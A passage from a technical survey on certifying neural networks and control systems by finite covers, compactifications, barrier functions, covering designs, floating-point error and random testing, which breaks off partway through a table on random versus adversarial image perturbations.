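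Otherwise the guarantee holds only if real disturbances are as smooth as the set assumes. The tests cannot establish this, since every tested input is in the set. The evidence has to come from the physical system, for example from a limit on how fast a motor can turn the wheel. Such limits do not constrain an attacker who can alter the signal after the sensor records it.

Designers can also enforce smoothness inside the model. Suppose the signals lie between −1 and 1, and a filter replaces each value with the average over the previous 0.1 seconds. The filtered signal changes by at most 20 per second, however rough the original was. About 10⁶¹ balls of radius 0.1 (10 · 2²⁰⁰) are enough to cover all the filtered signals from one second. That is still far too many to test, but without the filter no finite number would be enough. The tester can apply the tests to the part of the model after the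 filter.

The model can't respond to anything the filter removes. A 10-hertz tone averages to zero over 0.1 seconds, so the model treats it as silence. This is acceptable if the requirement concerns only the model's output, such as a limit on the force a controller applies. If the tone and silence require different responses, testing can't fix the model.

### A coarser topology

The other approach keeps every signal in the unit ball and changes what counts as close. The Banach–Alaoglu theorem, which Leonidas Alaoglu published in its general form in 1940, states that the closed unit ball of the dual of any normed space is compact in the *weak-\* topology*. The *dual* is the space of continuous linear functions that assign a number to each vector in the original space. In a Hilbert space, every such function is an inner product with some fixed vector, so the theorem applies to the unit ball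 of signals.

A weak-\* neighbourhood of a signal x consists of all the signals z that satisfy

|⟨z − x, yᵢ⟩| < η for each of y₁, …, y_k,

where the yᵢ are finitely many fixed signals. In effect, we take k measurements and treat two signals as close if the measurements nearly agree. Infinitely many directions remain unrestricted, so a neighbourhood can contain signals that are far apart in the ordinary distance. These much larger neighbourhoods are what make a finite cover possible.

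If the score is weak-\* continuous, a passed test guarantees that the model passes throughout some weak-\* neighbourhood of the tested input. If the model passes on every input in the ball, finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the ball, and the score has a positive minimum on it.

To count tests, we need a metric. On the unit ball, one that matches the weak-\* topology is

d_w(x, y) = the sum over n of 2⁻ⁿ · |⟨x − y, eₙ⟩|,

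where the eₙ are perpendicular unit vectors that together span the space. Suppose the score has Lipschitz constant 1 in this metric. A tester can try 25 evenly spaced values for each of the first four coordinates and set the rest to zero. Every signal in the ball is then within 0.04 · 15/16 + 1/16 = 0.1 of a tested input, so 25⁴ = 390,625 tests are enough if every score is above 0.1. (Some of these inputs lie outside the unit ball, with lengths of up to 1.92, so the score has to make sense there too.) The count is small because the assumption is so strong. All the coordinates after the fourth can together change the score by at most 1/16 when they move from zero to any other values the ball allows.

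Many useful scores are not weak-\* continuous. For any fixed signal y, the squares of the inner products ⟨eₙ, y⟩ add up to at most ‖y‖², so the inner products tend to zero as n grows. The sequence eₙ therefore converges to 0 in the weak-\* topology. Each eₙ has length 1, so the length ‖x‖ is not weak-\* continuous. If the eₙ are pure tones, the score 1/2 − ‖x‖², which is positive only for quiet signals, passes at silence and fails at every tone. Every weak-\* neighbourhood of silence contains some of these tones, so a pass at silence does not guarantee a pass throughout any such neighbourhood.

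A score qualifies if it depends continuously on finitely many linear measurements. A continuous score also qualifies if it depends only on the output of a smoothing filter, such as the moving average. The filter shrinks high-frequency tones towards zero, so it turns weak-\* convergence into ordinary convergence.

### The horofunction compactification

Bennett and Farjudian (2026), in *Robustness Analysis via Horofunction Compactification*, work in the same domain-theoretic framework that Zhou and colleagues applied to neural networks. An earlier construction in this framework gives the unit ball of certain sequence spaces the weak-\* topology, which can lose a lot of precision. To retain more information in a compact space, Bennett and Farjudian use a construction by Mikhail Gromov instead.

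The *horofunction compactification* represents each input by its distances to other inputs. Fix a base point x₀ and assign to each input z the function

h_z(x) = d(x, z) − d(x₀, z).

Each of these functions is zero at x₀ and has Lipschitz constant 1, so its value at x lies between −d(x, x₀) and d(x, x₀). The compact space consists of the functions h_z and their pointwise limits. It is compact because it is a closed subset of a product of closed intervals, one for each x. In reflexive Banach spaces, which include all Hilbert spaces, inputs converge to an input in the new space exactly when they converge to it in the old one.

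If the original space is separable, which means that some sequence of inputs z₁, z₂, … comes arbitrarily close to every input, the compact space has a metric:

d\*(x, y) = the sum over n of 2⁻ⁿ · min(1, |h_x(zₙ) − h_y(zₙ)|).

Bennett and Farjudian prove that no map into a compact metric space can preserve all the distances in the unit ball of an infinite-dimensional Banach space. Every subset of a compact metric space is totally bounded, so a distance-preserving map would make the unit ball totally bounded too. But the unit ball has no finite cover by balls of small radius. By contrast, the interval (0, 1) is totally bounded, and it can be placed inside the compact interval [0, 1] with its distances preserved.

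What they obtain instead is an inequality. Moving from x to y changes each value h_x(zₙ) by at most 2 · d(x, y), and the weights add up to 1, so

d\*(x, y) ≤ 2 · d(x, y).

Small disturbances of an input therefore remain small in the compact space, which allows safety analyses to be transferred from that space to the original system. A safety analysis takes a set of states and returns a verdict such as "safe". If the analysis on the compact space is continuous in a suitable sense, the "safe" verdicts of the transferred analysis also hold under small enough disturbances.

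The inequality goes in the wrong direction for test balls. A finite cover in d\* is useful only if the score cannot change much between inputs that are close in d\*, and a Lipschitz constant in the original distance doesn't guarantee that. Two inputs whose functions agree at the first seven points z₁, …, z₇ are less than 0.01 apart in d\*, however far apart they are in the original distance. Using a test ball of radius 0.01 in d\* therefore requires the strong assumption that the score barely changes among all inputs that match the tested one at those seven points.

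The paper's main example compares the precision of the two constructions on the set of perpendicular unit vectors e₁, e₂, e₃, …. The weak-\* version adds their limit, 0, which is a genuine input. An analysis can then no longer tell the set of tones from the set of tones plus silence. In the horofunction version, with x₀ = 0 and ordinary Euclidean length, the functions converge to

φ(x) = √(1 + ‖x‖²) − 1,

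which is not h_z for any input z. Mapping the enlarged set back to the original space therefore returns exactly the original tones.

The constructions differ in that horofunctions record length. In a Hilbert space, a bounded sequence converges in the compact space when its lengths and its inner products with every fixed signal converge. The score 1/2 − ‖x‖² is therefore continuous there. However, horofunctions offer little improvement among signals of equal length. Bennett and Farjudian point out that the compactification of the unit sphere of a Hilbert space has the same topology as the closed unit ball with its weak topology.

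The compact space loses information about distances. Every even-numbered tone e₂, e₄, … is √2 away from every odd-numbered one, but in the compact space both sequences converge to φ. If a model passes on every even tone and fails on every odd one, an analysis on the compact space cannot separate the passes from the failures, because both sets have φ as a limit point.

Bennett and Farjudian's construction is still theoretical. They give an explicit countable collection of sets for approximating closed sets in the sequence spaces ℓ_p with 1 < p < ∞, but they have not established in general when a computer can work with it. They also leave the function spaces L_p for later work, although the root-mean-square case, p = 2, has the same geometry as ℓ₂.

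### Learning on compact sets and testing on them

The theory of neural operators relies heavily on compact input sets. Universal approximation theorems show that, for any continuous operator and any chosen error, some neural operator stays within that error everywhere on a compact set of input functions. Liu and Shen describe a common design, in which an encoder reduces the input function to m numbers, a network processes them, and a decoder turns the result into a function. If the m numbers determine the input to within δ, encoding adds at most a multiple of ω(δ) to the error, where ω(δ) is the most the true operator can change over a distance δ. The network and decoder add their own errors. On a compact set, a finite m is enough for any δ above zero.

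This design also helps a tester because the output depends on only m numbers, even when the input is rough. A finite cover of the possible values of those numbers can therefore establish properties of the output for a whole ball of functions. It cannot establish that the output is correct, because the true operator may depend on details that the encoder discards. Fourier neural operators do not fit this design exactly, because each layer cuts off high frequencies in one branch but lets them through in another, which processes the function point by point.

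Universal approximation does not bound the size of the network. Lanthaler (2024), in *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators*, proves a lower bound on the memory needed. Let K be a compact set of input functions. For any ε up to 1/3, an architecture needs at least N(K, 6ε) bits to represent every 1-Lipschitz operator from K to [−1, 1] with error at most ε.

The proof takes N(K, 6ε) inputs that are at least 6ε apart and places a bump of height 3ε around some of them. The bumps do not overlap, so each can be present or absent independently, which gives 2 to the power N(K, 6ε) different operators. Any two of them differ by 3ε at some input, so no single setting of the weights can be within ε of both. Each operator therefore needs its own setting, which requires at least N(K, 6ε) bits.

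For the steering records, N(K, 0.06) = 2¹⁶, so reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes at least 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. Reaching 0.001 takes at least 2¹⁶⁶ bits, or about 10⁵⁰. In general, if the metric entropy of K grows at least as fast as (1/ε)^(d/s), the number of bits grows at least like exp(c · (1/ε)^(d/s)) for some positive constant c.

Earlier work had shown that networks with special activation functions could reach the same accuracy with far fewer parameters. Lanthaler's bound is consistent with this because each parameter can have a very large number of digits. He also shows that the requirement is still exponential for the average error over random inputs, instead of the worst error, under mild conditions on how the inputs vary. Fourier neural operators with a limit on the size of their weights need exponentially many parameters to approximate a typical Lipschitz operator.

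These bounds apply to learning an operator, and testing one is a separate problem. Lanthaler's bound is for an architecture that must represent every Lipschitz operator, whereas a tester examines one trained model. The same covering number appears in both problems because a bump that a learner has to store is also a dip that a tester has to rule out. But a model that always scores 0.06 can be stored as one number, and with L = 1 a tester who sees only scores still needs at least 65,536 tests on the steering records. Conversely, an operator made of 1.1 plus a huge number of tiny bumps may be impossible to store accurately, yet one test is enough, because the record that stays at 0 scores at least 1.1 and is within 1 of every other record.

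The number of coordinates and the size of the network can also differ greatly, as they do for Liu and Shen's box. With α = 2, nine coordinates describe every sequence in the box to within 0.01, and in general the number needed grows only like a power of the accuracy required. But Lanthaler and Stuart had earlier shown that, for some smooth functions of these sequences, the number of nonzero weights in a ReLU network has to grow exponentially.

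Stronger assumptions about the operator greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn it. *Minimax Operator Learning for Holomorphic Maps between Hilbert Spaces* (Hoang, Wang and Zech, 2026) studies *holomorphic* operators, which are smooth enough to extend to complex-valued inputs. The solution operator for Darcy flow is one example. The inputs come from a box whose jth side shrinks like j^(−s), and t measures how quickly the output coordinates shrink. With n noisy examples, the best possible mean squared error falls roughly like n^(−2κ/(2κ+1)), where κ is the smaller of s − 1/2 and t. For s = 2 and t = 1.5, ten times as many examples reduce the error by a factor of about 5.6. For general Lipschitz operators, no method achieves an error that falls like a power of 1/n.

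A trained model may lack this property even if the physical operator has it. A ReLU network is not holomorphic because it has kinks, and a model with a small average error can still have a large error on a rare input.

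## Finite covers that have been computed

People have computed finite covers only when the input space has few dimensions or when some structure makes most of the tests unnecessary. Some early examples are for simulated physical systems, such as a model of a vehicle or an electrical circuit. A test is one run of the simulation, the input is the starting state, and the test fails if the system ever enters an unsafe state.

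### Simulation runs

In *Verification Using Simulation* (2006), Girard and Pappas showed how finitely many runs can prove that a system is safe for infinitely many starting states. They use a *bisimulation function* φ(x, y), which measures the gap between two states and never increases as both evolve. If a run always keeps a gap of at least d from every unsafe state, any run that starts less than d away from it stays less than d away, so it can't reach an unsafe state either. With φ as the metric and a run's smallest gap to an unsafe state as the score, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and the certified radius equals the margin.

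Julius, Fainekos and colleagues (2007), in *Robust Test Generation and Coverage for Hybrid Systems*, give a formula for systems that follow a linear equation, dx/dt = Ax + b. They take

φ(x, y) = (x − y)ᵀ M (x − y),

where M is a matrix, so the test balls are ellipsoids. The difference z = x − y satisfies dz/dt = Az, so φ changes at the rate zᵀ(AᵀM + MA)z. A suitable M makes this zero or negative for every z, and one exists exactly when the system is stable. (Strictly, this φ is the square of a metric.)

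For linear systems, Girard and Pappas also bound the number of runs in terms of the distance between the reachable states and the unsafe ones. A few runs are enough when this distance is large, and more are needed as it shrinks. Similarly, a net on a compact set needs more points as the smallest score approaches zero, and the tester can't finish if that score is exactly zero.

Julius and colleagues applied the idea to *hybrid systems*, which switch between different equations of motion. In their benchmark, an object moves across a 3 by 3 grid of squares, and the velocity it is pushed towards depends on the square it is in. The state has two position and two velocity coordinates. The object must avoid one square and eventually reach another.

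Switching makes the test balls smaller, because two runs that start close together may leave a square through different sides and then follow different equations. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last square a run visits. It calculates how far another run could stray there without becoming unsafe, and which part of the entry side leads to runs within that distance. In the previous square, it treats exits outside that part as forbidden and repeats the calculation, continuing until it reaches the start. Every run that begins in the resulting ellipsoid visits the same squares in the same order and stays safe.

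This property is stronger than safety, and it has the same problem as a classifier's decision boundary. In one experiment, 25 runs from a grid of starting positions split into two groups that took different routes. No ellipsoid around a starting position on the line between the groups can have this property, even if both routes are safe. The estimated coverage was 48 per cent.

Nine runs were enough to cover another set, in which the starting positions filled a square 0.6 wide and the starting velocity was fixed. A plot shows the ellipses covering the whole set, but the program estimated the coverage at only 72 per cent. It had no practical way to calculate the overlap between the set and an ellipsoid that extends beyond it, so it counted only the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the overlap, which misses the corners. A single run that covered an entire square would count as covering π/4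 of it, or 79 per cent, and one that covered an entire four-dimensional box would count as covering only 31 per cent.

On a harder problem, 300 runs covered an estimated 7 per cent of the starting states, an estimate that is again too low by an unknown amount. Both sets vary in only two coordinates, position in the easy case and velocity in the hard one, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the difference. Julius and colleagues say that a set is easy to cover when it is thin and its runs meet the requirements by a wide margin. They don't explain the 7 per cent, but their method produces small ellipsoids when a run passes close to the unsafe square or to a point where nearby runs would take a different route. An earlier study had used the verifier PHAVer to prove that every run from this set is safe. When a system was clearly unsafe, ten runs were enough to show it.

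### Camera positions instead of images

In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) use a cover to check a neural network that reads images. Their program, Tiler, puts an upper limit on the network's error over every image that a camera could take in a simple simulated world. They describe this as the first verification that a network's output is correct, to within a tolerance, on every input of interest.

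The world is a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera can move up to 40 units (of about 5 centimetres each) to either side of the centre and turn up to 60 degrees either way. It produces grey images of 32 by 32 pixels. Yang and Rinard trained a small convolutional network on 130,000 of these images to estimate the camera's offset and angle.

Tiler divides the offsets and angles into cells of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, which gives 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles. For each tile it does the following:

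1. It records the range of true offsets and angles in the cell.
2. It calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can have while the camera is in the cell. These ranges form a box in the space of images.
3. It solves four optimisation problems to find the smallest and largest offset and the smallest and largest angle that the network could output for any image in the box.
4. It compares the outputs with the true values.

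If the true offset in a cell lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.7 and 10.6, the error is at most 0.6, the difference between 10.6 and 10.0.

The 3.84 million optimisation problems took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over half a second of processor time each. Yang and Rinard compared the guaranteed limits with the largest errors they found by sampling camera positions within every cell:

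| Quantity | Guaranteed maximum error | Largest error found by sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | 12.66 units | 9.12 units |
| Angle | 7.13 degrees | 4.08 degrees |

The true maximum offset error is therefore between 9.12 and 12.66 units, or roughly 46 to 63 centimetres. But for 99 per cent of camera positions, the error is guaranteed to be below 2.65 units.

The gap between the two columns has two causes. Tiler compares the whole range of outputs with the whole range of true values, so even a perfect network would get an error limit of 0.1, the width of a cell. The box of pixel values also contains images that no camera position in the cell could produce, and the network may do badly on those. Since the gap in the offset is 3.54 units, the second cause must account for most of it. Smaller cells reduce both effects but increase the number of problems. Very large cells also slow the program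 down, because each problem becomes much harder. The total time was lowest with cells about 0.2 wide.

Covering the whole image space, with 1,024 pixels between 0 and 1, would take 5¹⁰²⁴ balls of radius 0.1, or about 10⁷¹⁶. Tiler instead covers a two-dimensional set of camera positions, which is enough because every image of interest comes from a point in that set and Yang and Rinard know the exact map from positions to images. The number of tiles depends on the number of camera parameters but not on the number of pixels, which affects how long each optimisation problem takes. A third parameter with 800 steps would extend the computation from 15 hours to about 16 months, if each problem took equally long.

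The camera model also supplies the true answer for every image, so Tiler can certify correctness, whereas the certificates for image classifiers guarantee only a stable label. The guarantee depends on this model, which assumes a fixed camera height, a flat road, lines of known width and brightness, and a completely black sky. Shadows, rain, worn paint or another vehicle could produce images outside the cover. A user could check whether a new image lies in one of the 960,000 boxes. If it does, the network's output lies within the limits for that box; otherwise there is no guarantee.

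### Nets for controllers

More recent work uses covers of the state space to check controllers. A controller has to keep a system safe indefinitely, which no single simulation run can show. A *control barrier function* h reduces this to a statement about one step. It is positive on every unsafe state, and the states with h(x) ≤ 0 form the set that the system should stay in. If f(x) is the next state under the controller, the tester has to show that

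h(f(x)) ≤ 0 whenever h(x) ≤ 0.

A system that starts in the set then never leaves it.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, check this condition with ε-nets. At each point c of the net they test a stricter inequality, which in their example is

h(f(c)) ≤ 0.8 · h(c) − 0.01.

At the edge of the set, where h(c) = 0, a pass leaves a margin of 0.01. Further inside, where h(c) = −1, the margin is 0.81. If h and f have Lipschitz constants L_h and L_f, then h(f(x)) has Lipschitz constant L_h · L_f, and the certified radius is the margin divided by this product. With Mulagaleti and Del Prete's estimates of 1.69 and 1.43, the radius is about 0.004 at the edge and 0.34 where h = −1. They therefore divide the set into bands by the value of h and use coarser nets in the inner bands.

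Their example is a two-dimensional oscillator that has to stay outside a small circle and inside a large one. They certified three versions of the condition, each also requiring the next state to be inside the set by some margin. For the weakest version, the bands reduced the number of samples from 2,064,837 to 111,581, and the check took 5.7 seconds on a laptop. For the strictest, the number fell from 2,788,210 to 273,676, and the check took 15.1 seconds.

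The bands don't prevent exponential growth. To guarantee that every state lies within ε of a grid point in Euclidean distance, the spacing can be at most 2ε/√n in n dimensions. For a box with sides of length 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives:

| Dimensions | Grid points per side | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 4 | 50 | 6,250,000 |
| 6 | 62 | about 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| 10 | 80 | about 10¹⁹ |

Mulagaleti and Del Prete also derive a version with random samples, which gives a net only with a chosen level of confidence. It also requires a number of samples exponential in the dimension.

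The Lipschitz constants are a weaker part of the certificate. Established methods can bound L_h when h is a neural network. For L_f, the paper suggests taking the largest ratio of output distance to input distance over many sampled pairs of states. This gives only a lower bound on L_f, so the net may have gaps.

### Boxes that need only their corners

For some systems, monotonicity can replace the Lipschitz constant. A system is *monotone* if increasing any coordinate of the state never decreases any coordinate of the next state. In a simple traffic model, for example, adding cars to one stretch of road never reduces the number of cars anywhere later on. Suppose also that increasing any coordinate of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe, just as adding cars to an overcrowded road leaves it overcrowded. Then if the system stays safe when it starts from the highest corner of a box of states, it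 stays safe from every other state in the box.

Suppose a model has many interacting populations that each start between 0 and 0.4, and the system becomes unsafe if any of them exceeds 0.5. Suppose also that the run starting with every population at 0.4 stays at or above every other run, in every coordinate and at every step. If that run stays below 0.5 for K steps and ends with every population at 0.4 or lower, the next K steps can't go higher than the first K. This one run therefore proves that the system is safe forever from every starting state, however many populations there are.

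Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extend this to systems with disturbances or control inputs. They use a barrier function h that is itself monotone, and prove that one exists exactly when the system is safe. In the simplest version, they divide the state space into boxes and check for each box, with lowest corner a and highest corner b, that

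if h(a) ≤ 0, then h(f(b)) ≤ 0.

To see why checking these two corners is enough, take any state x in the box with h(x) ≤ 0. Since a ≤ x, we also have h(a) ≤ 0, and the check then gives h(f(x)) ≤ h(f(b)) ≤ 0. The earlier lower bound on the number of tests doesn't apply, because it relied on a dip that could lie between the tested inputs, and a monotone system can't have a failure inside a box whose highest corner is safe.

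The barrier function is a neural network with an architecture that makes it monotone. Alavi and colleagues train it on the corner checks and have a proof once it satisfies all of them. Their largest examples include:

| System | Dimensions | Samples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interacting populations | 2,000 | 2,301 | 62 seconds |
| Oscillators, all connected | 9,000 | 9,007 | 6.6 minutes |
| Traffic on a freeway | 1,000 | 151,001 | 9 minutes |
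| Oscillators on a power-grid layout | 13,659 | 13,666 | 13 minutes |
| Ribosomes moving along RNA | 1,000 | 16,001 | 3.9 hours |

For the population model in two dimensions, a method based on Lipschitz constants needed a million samples and the monotone method needed nine. In 50 dimensions, the monotone method used 57 samples. The Lipschitz method would have needed at least 2⁵⁰ samples, and it ran out of memory.

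Alavi and colleagues prove that the number of samples grows only in proportion to the dimension, but they assume that the number of boxes doesn't grow with the dimension. Even a two-dimensional traffic model needed 103,000 boxes when each check covered only one step. Checking more steps allows larger boxes, and the checks for the 1,000-dimensional traffic model covered 50,000 steps.

The method also assumes that the system is monotone, which the tester has to know from another source, such as the physics. Any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but the larger system may include behaviour that the original doesn't have, so the proof can fail even when the original system is safe.

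### Covering sets of pixels

Most covers computed for image classifiers cover the neighbourhood of a single image. In one version, an attacker may change at most t pixels, by any amount, and the distance between two images is the number of pixels in which they differ. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so there are about 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ways to choose four of them and 3.2 × 10¹⁴ ways to choose six. Verifying each choice separately is not feasible.

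If a network's label stays the same however a certain 34 pixels change, it also stays the same however any four of those 34 change. To check every set of t pixels, it is therefore enough to check a collection of larger sets, called blocks, such that every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call such a collection a *covering design*. The smallest interesting example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Every pair of points lies on a line, so for a seven-pixel image and t = 2, seven checks replace 21.

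In *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs*, Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) build their blocks from larger geometries of the same kind. These geometries exist only for certain numbers of points, and 784 isn't one of them, so their program, CoVerD, starts with a geometry that has more points, assigns the 784 pixels to points chosen at random and deletes the rest. What remains of the blocks still covers every set of t pixels. The blocks now differ in size, and this allows the collections for t = 4 to be on average 8 per cent smaller than the best general lower bound for blocks of equal size.

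In one run with t = 4, the geometry had 292,561 points and the same number of blocks, or about one block for every 53,000 sets of four pixels. The blocks averaged about 34 pixels each. CoVerD passed them to GPUPoly, a fast verifier that runs on graphics processors. GPUPoly succeeds on about 94 per cent of 34-pixel blocks and takes 16 milliseconds for each. When it failed on a block, CoVerD covered that block with smaller ones and tried again. The run needed 659,326 calls to GPUPoly and took 23.49 minutes on eight processors.

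Another geometry had larger blocks, of about 41 pixels each, and only 137,561 of them, but GPUPoly succeeds on only 66 per cent of blocks that size. CoVerD estimated that the extra splitting would make the analysis take 28 minutes instead of 21.

CoVerD proved robustness 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, for t = 4 and 5.1 times as fast for t = 5. It also proved some cases with t = 6 within 42 minutes. On a harder set of problems with t = 5 and t = 6, it finished 73 per cent of them within a five-hour limit.

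*Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) has since tightened the check of each block. The original GPUPoly check allows for every pixel in a block changing at once, although the attacker can change only t of them. If changing the four pixels in a block could lower a linear score by 3, 2, 1 and 1, the original check allows for a fall of 7, but with t = 2 the score can fall by at most 5. With the tighter limits, larger blocks pass, so CoVerD needs fewer of them. On its hardest robustness problems, it now runs 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast.

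The cover is still necessary, because without it the improved check often failed even when only one pixel could change. On one Fashion-MNIST network, an exact verifier had shown that 83 of the first 100 test images were correctly classified and robust to one-pixel changes, but the improved check alone proved none of them robust. Even with the cover, each result applies to only one image.

### Rounding errors

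A certificate can also fail because computers round their calculations. A verifier is *sound* if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that the result of a floating-point calculation depends on the order of the operations. For example, computing 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right in double precision can give 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 has too many digits to store exactly. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Two machines that add the same numbers in different orders may therefore run slightly different versions of the same network.

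Two inputs can be as close together as the number format allows and still produce outputs that differ by a fixed rounding error, so the network that the computer runs has no useful Lipschitz constant at very small distances. Lipschitz constants are usually overestimates, and the slack this leaves might make the error harmless. Murray (2026) examined whether the error matters in practice in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

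Murray attacked a certifier that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic and has a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network also uses exact arithmetic. On each of three image classifiers, a search found false certificates, where the classifier gave a different label to a neighbour within the certified radius. The radii were tiny, between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people normally use, a separate search found no false certificates for ordinary test images.

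The result changed when Murray assumed that an attacker could alter the network's weights. He added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and the Lipschitz constants don't change. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values increased the rounding errors about a million-fold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 370 certificates were false, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

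Murray's solution is to keep the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bound how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball. The margin then has to exceed L · ε plus this rounding allowance. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false. It also rejected some inputs that the old one had accepted:

| Test set | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, allowing for rounding | After measuring some of the rounding error |
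|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

For the last column, Murray also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the allowance. CIFAR-10 loses the most because the allowance grows with the size of the inputs, and its inputs are large compared with the radius. Another network with the same architecture lost only 1.16 percentage points on a set of handwritten characters. Each check takes a few milliseconds. The allowance causes no loss in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic it is so large that the method certifies no inputs.

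The same correction applies to a cover. If rounding can change any score by up to e, the measured score at the centre of a ball may be e too high, and the score the computer would produce elsewhere in the ball may be e too low. Every centre of an r-net must therefore score above L · r + 2e. With e = 0.01, the 25 tests on the unit square would need scores above 0.42 instead of 0.4.

Most verifiers make no such correction. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and Marabou among those that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Tiler's optimisation problems also assume exact arithmetic in the network. With ordinary weights, rounding errors are unlikely to noticeably affect an error limit of 12.66 units, but a network with weights altered like Murray's could exceed the limit without any change in the exact calculation.

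## What random tests and attacks show without a cover

A tester who cannot cover the input set can instead draw inputs at random from a probability distribution and bound the model's *failure rate*, p. The failure rate is the probability that the model fails on an input drawn from that distribution. This method needs no Lipschitz constant or metric.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the tester draws N inputs independently and the model passes on all of them. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so all N pass with probability (1 − p)^N. If the failure rate were 0.1 per cent or more, the probability of 3,000 passes would be at most

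0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0497.

If a system passes 3,000 random tests with no failures, its failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. For N passes the bound is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3.

The confidence level describes the testing procedure. If a model fails at least 0.1 per cent of the time, at most one in 20 testers would see it pass all 3,000 random tests. The model also has to stay fixed. If an engineer repairs it until it passes a particular set of 3,000 inputs, those passes no longer support the bound.

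The same calculation applies to scores. Anderson and Sojoudi (2020), in *Data-Driven Assessment of Deep Neural Networks with Random Input Uncertainty*, distinguish the lowest score over all inputs from the highest threshold that a random input's score meets or exceeds with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.001, the lowest score among 3,000 random inputs is, with 95 per cent confidence, no higher than that threshold, but it can be far above the lowest score over all inputs.

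The calculation doesn't depend on the dimension or compactness of the input set, so it also works when the inputs are functions. Take the pure tones e₁, e₂, e₃, …, which finitely many small balls cannot cover. Suppose the tester picks tone n with probability 2⁻ⁿ and the model passes all 3,000 tests. The tester can then be 95 per cent confident that the failing tones have a combined probability below 0.1 per cent. But the tones from the eleventh onwards have a combined probability of only 0.098 per cent, so the model could fail on all of them.

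Changing the probabilities moves the gap in random testing but doesn't close it. Every probability distribution on a complete, separable metric space puts all but an arbitrarily small share of its probability on some compact set. Choosing a distribution therefore has a similar effect to limiting the inputs to a compact set, except that inputs outside it can still occur.

### Failures that random tests miss

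A failure region can contain a whole ball and still have negligible probability. Suppose a model fails on every 28 by 28 image within 0.1 of some image c, in the maximum-pixel distance, and this ball lies inside the unit cube of images. The ball has sides 0.2 long, so it fills 0.2⁷⁸⁴ of the cube, or about 10⁻⁵⁴⁸. If a computer had run a billion random tests a second since the Big Bang, the chance that any of them landed in the ball would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵²².

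The zero-failure bound is correct here, since the failure rate under the uniform distribution is negligible. But that rate is the wrong quantity if someone can choose the input, or if inputs in use are often images like c rather than the static that fills most of the cube.

Larger failure regions are a problem for a different reason, which is that almost every input is close to one. Suppose the failing images fill 0.1 per cent of the cube, about the most that 3,000 passes allow. We can convert each pixel value into a normally distributed number with the same rank, so that 0.5 becomes 0. Converting back shrinks every distance to at most 0.399 times its size. For normally distributed points, a known inequality states that a set with a given probability gains the least from a border of width t when it is a half-space. A half-space with a probability of 0.1 per cent starts 3.09 standard deviations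 from the centre, and a border of width 6.18 brings it to 99.9 per cent. At least 99.9 per cent of all images therefore lie within

0.399 × 6.18 ≈ 2.47

of a failure in Euclidean distance, however many pixels they have. For a 28 by 28 image, that is a typical change of 0.09 per pixel. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels it is 0.006, or less than two of the 256 brightness levels. Reducing the failure rate to one in a billion increases the distance only to 3.63.

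Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe a more general theorem by Shafahi and others, which assumes that each class of images has its own distribution with a bounded density. As the number of pixels grows, the probability that an image is misclassified, or can be made so by a change of a given mean squared size, approaches 1. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) cites similar results for spheres, balls and cubes. If a classifier divides one of these sets into a few parts of non-negligible size, most points are close to a point in another part. The theorems are weaker for real photographs, which seem to occupy a tiny part of the cube and so have a very high density there.

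### Random and chosen changes to an image

Random noise rarely finds these nearby failures, but an attacker who knows the gradient can move straight towards them. Suppose an image is a distance ε from a flat decision boundary and we add a random change drawn from a ball of radius 2ε. In two dimensions the change crosses the boundary about 20 per cent of the time. In 3,072 dimensions the probability is about 10⁻¹⁹⁴, because the change is spread over all the directions and only one leads straight to the boundary. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that this probability shrinks exponentially with the dimension.

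They also measured the effect. For three image collections, they trained a separate network to distinguish each pair of classes, and for ImageNet they used two existing classifiers. They first looked for a small change that flipped each label. Wherever they found one, they tried 2,000 random changes of up to 2, 5 or 10 times its Euclidean length. The last three columns give the share of these attackable images on which at least one random change succeeded:

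| Test images | Accuracy | Attackable | Random, 2× | Random, 5× | Random, 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
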